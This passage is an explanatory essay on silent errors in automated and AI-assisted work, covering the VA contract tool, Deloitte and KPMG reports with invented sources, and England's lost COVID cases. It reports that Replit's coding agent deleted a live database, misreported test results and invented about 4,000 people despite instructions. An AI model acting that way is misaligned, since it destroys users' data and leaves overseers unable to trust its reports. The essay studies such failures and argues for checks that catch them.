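An exact lookup would have prevented these errors, because USASpending, a public database of federal spending, holds the correct values. If a contract number had no match there, the lookup would have returned nothing, and someone would have had to investigate. Even without the database, counting how often each value occurred would have shown that $34 million appeared about 1,100 times.

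The tool also flagged more than 2,000 contracts as munchable, a judgment that can't be checked against any database. The prompt exempted contracts that directly supported patient care, but gave little information about which services hospitals depend on. The model flagged several contracts for internet connections. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had recorded every field for that contract as "not found", and its stated reason for flagging it was that it had no evidence of essential medical work.

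Simple rules would have stopped some of these flags. The software could have refused to judge a contract with no extracted details, and marked every document it had cut off at 10,000 characters. A current model could read the whole contract, which would probably remove many of the errors, but someone would still have to define what the hospitals can't do without. Contract staff could also have reviewed a random sample of the flagged contracts to estimate how many flags were wrong. Instead, ProPublica found that the only prompt changes made in response to past mistakes dealt with contracts the model had *failed* to flag. Such changes make a model flag more contracts, and nobody was measuring how many of the extra flags were wrong.

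Lavingia acknowledged the errors. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said department staff later corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended without human review. Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, called DOGE's review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff had reviewed each decision several times.

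### What the tool changed

Nobody outside the department knows how many contracts it cancelled because of the tool. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. The flags may not have caused those cancellations, since DOGE had been choosing contracts to cut before Lavingia arrived. *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) reports that the department planned to end 875 contracts, backed off some of those cuts after news reports about the services involved, and announced 585 cancellations in March, the month Lavingia wrote the tool.

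The quality of the human review is also uncertain. Before the tool existed, an internal email limited staff to 255 characters to justify keeping a contract, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to respond. ProPublica's account doesn't establish whether staff reviewed the tool's list under similar conditions. If they did, they would have had little chance to catch its mistakes.

The department's own records don't settle the matter. Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, according to ProPublica, while the department's lists had dozens fewer and many errors. In a complaint published by ProPublica, two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate and said they still had no complete and accurate list. A New York Times investigation, carried by The Spokesman-Review, found that the department had also claimed credit for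 cancelling prosthetic leg and wheelchair contracts that were still running.

### A wrong sum, invented people and an invented crisis

Western Australia's government paid the consultancy Deloitte A$166,000 to analyse the costs and benefits of merging three universities. Stanciuc (2026), citing Guardian Australia, writes in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that Deloitte's report gave a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. The report also contained AI-generated references to sources that don't exist. Deloitte had said it used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread.

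Nobody has shown that a model produced the wrong total, and people make mistakes like this without AI. Either way, a spreadsheet formula would have added the two costs correctly, and a reader with a calculator could have caught the error. The government said it had been told that the mistakes didn't affect the report's modelling or findings. It asked for a quick refund. In November it suspended Deloitte from government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

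According to *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed* (Umesh, 2026), KPMG withdrew a global report about AI in June 2026 because several of its case studies were inaccurate and had apparently come from a model.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an app with Replit's coding agent, complained publicly that it had deleted a live database. The deletion was an obvious failure and got most of the attention. But Lemkin also said that the agent had misreported test results and created a database of about 4,000 people who didn't exist, although he had repeatedly told it not to invent data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced a separation between test and live databases.

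An exact load can't create a person, because every row it writes comes from a row it read. Software could have caught the invented people by checking that each record had a source, such as a sign-up or an imported file. Separating the databases helps keep test records out of live data, but it wouldn't correct a false test report.

A model can also turn a loud failure into a silent error. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. Each night, one job summarises about 290 notes in pieces, and a model then looks for themes across the summaries. One night it went like this:

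1. A malformed character in a note cut off a request to a model.
2. The server rejected the request with an error message, "HTTP Error 400".
3. A logging function wrote the error message into the same stream as the summaries, so the program stored it as if it were a summary.
4. The final model received several of these messages and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
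5. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

No such crisis had occurred. A program that adds up numbers would probably have stopped at the words "HTTP Error 400" in the last step, much as the load stops when the shop's till sends "a hundred" for a numeric column, but a language model accepts any text. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate stream. A rule that rejected any summary beginning with "HTTP Error" would also have caught this case.

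### 15,841 cases and a full spreadsheet

Exact software can lose data just as silently. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, England's system for reporting COVID-19 tests left 15,841 positive cases out of the daily figures and was late passing them to contact tracers. Public Health England automatically copied laboratory results into Excel templates, which used an old file format limited to 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the process dropped the rest without raising an alarm.

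Comparing the number of cases in each laboratory's file with the number in the template after the load would have caught the error on the first day. If the file has 1,600 cases and the template has 1,400, 200 are missing. This check requires no medical knowledge and no model, because a load should write exactly as many cases as it reads. A database would also have avoided the limit. Excel's newer format, which allows more than a million rows, would have avoided it until a file outgrew that.

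The consequences may have been far worse than those of any model error described here. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) compared areas of England that happened to be affected more or less by the delay. Infections and deaths rose more in the areas with more delayed cases, and they estimated that the error led to over 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths. These figures depend on the areas being otherwise comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that processing is safe just because it is exact.

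Once someone found the fault in the exact pipeline, the agency could count what was missing, because the laboratory files still held every case. It could then pass the cases to the tracers and correct the daily figures. The errors in the Department of Veterans Affairs' contract values are just as easy to count, by comparing each value with USASpending. But someone who understands the service has to read a contract to find out whether the tool wrongly marked it as munchable.

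### Who notices a silent error

Reporters learned of the wrong contract values because a source gave them the program's results. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes how they received an SD card with the code and some of its output. Lavingia had published a version of the script in late March, with Musk's approval, more than two months before ProPublica's article. The published script showed that the program cut off documents at 10,000 characters, but only the output showed that 1,100 contracts had the same value.

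In Western Australia, critics spotted the invented references, starting with a post on Reddit. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with identifying the errors. Journalists found the wrong sums in the appendix only after Deloitte had called the errors minor. The published account doesn't describe Deloitte's own checks, but Deloitte missed a total that was A$260 million too low.

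Wu's record is more systematic, since it covers all 22 silent failures that Wu fully investigated in one system over eight weeks in 2026. Nearly all of the system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks passed while the failures were going on. People noticed about 70% of the failures from the system's output, for example because a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

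These numbers come from one system, and the person who wrote it also investigated its failures and classified them with the help of an AI model. Wu calls the shares of each discovery channel qualitative. Wu also leaves out any failure that a test caught in time, which explains why tests caught almost none of the failures counted. The 70% is therefore a share of the failures that got past the tests, and people may notice far fewer where nobody reads the output closely.

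In only four of the 22 incidents did the system turn an error into plausible content, and in one of those an ordinary fallback script produced the filler text. Eight came from steps that someone forgot or from faulty diagnostic tools. In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking both a backup and the diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and the automated system recorded that as normal. Most of what Wu found could happen in any automated system, as it did with the spreadsheets in England.

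The checks can also be broken without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had been passing for months without testing anything, because the program looked for their code under the wrong name and ran an empty script each time. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something that a check should have caught and seeing the check still pass. A company could test its own checks the same way, for instance by adding a duplicate order to a copy of the data.

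Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks would have fully caught none of them in advance and given a partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. Checks work for mistakes that someone has already thought of, so Wu now also spends 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as a user would. A model that reviews each day's output the next day has found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had bugs of its own and once reported that a text was cut off when it wasn't.

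Outside auditors can find errors by checking a claim against independent records. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, did this with DOGE's public list of savings (GAO, 2026). DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings from ending a military health contract. The auditors found from contract documents and federal procurement data that nobody had ended the contract or reduced its value. Defense News (2026) reports that the claim was still on DOGE's website in July 2026. Nothing in the account suggests that a model produced the figure, but the case shows how long a wrong number can stay published.

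### What reaches company filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether listed companies disclose serious errors in their reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where investors might expect to learn of them. They took 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms reported by the press and others, and matched them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

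| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 (1.0%) |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

To check for missed disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found none. The general language was often only loosely connected to the incident, and it matched both the technology and the harm for just 84 of the 278 incidents.

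Companies disclosed few incidents, and most of those had large financial effects or led to legal action. Zillow, a property company that used an algorithm to help it buy houses, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its self-driving car business, Cruise. A wrong figure in an internal report would rarely cost enough to appear in a filing, even if someone found it.

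The companies didn't necessarily break the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most of the 307 incidents may not have met that standard. The incidents are also weak evidence about data pipelines, since Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of them, and many concern products such as recommendation systems and self-driving cars. But the study does show that a search of company filings would miss nearly all the incidents that the press had already covered.

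*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined over 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of these mentions were generic, so the rise is weak evidence that companies are finding more errors.

### Why incident reports cannot give an error rate

Incident reports don't record how many answers a tool gave, and they count a wrong answer only if someone notices it, traces it to the tool and makes it public:

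reported incidents = wrong answers × share noticed × share traced to the tool × share made public

A tool that makes fewer errors can have more reported incidents. Suppose one company's tool gives 10,000 wrong answers a year. Staff notice 30% of them and trace 20% of those to the tool, and 1% of the traced errors become public, which makes six reported incidents. Another company's tool gives 1,000 wrong answers a year, but its staff notice 90% and trace half of those to the tool, and 10% of the traced errors become public, which makes 45 incidents.

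Incident records are more likely to miss silent errors than crashes, because people notice silent errors less often. Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 incidents, excluded 398 that named no identifiable firm and 400 whose organisation they couldn't match with confidence, and could match only 307 to a listed company in the US. They warn against generalising from their sample to all corporate AI incidents. Wu's record has a similar gap, because it can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

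The tool that reviewed the veterans' contracts has no known error rate. ProPublica found about 1,100 contracts with the same suspicious value, about $34 million, but some may really have been worth that much, and the tool may have misread other contracts in less obvious ways. Nobody has published the total number of contracts the tool processed, which is also needed to calculate the rate. The companies that run such tools are better placed to measure errors, but Uber's and OpenAI's accounts of their query tools don't give the share of wrong answers.

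Some organisations would struggle to measure silent errors. The Department of Veterans Affairs gives its clinicians two AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Its inspector general examined them between October 2025 and February 2026 (VA OIG, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026) and found that the department lacked proper oversight of the tools, which created risks for patients and limited its ability to monitor errors (FedScoop, 2026). If a department with limited monitoring receives few reports of wrong answers, it can't tell whether the tools are accurate or its clinicians have missed the mistakes.
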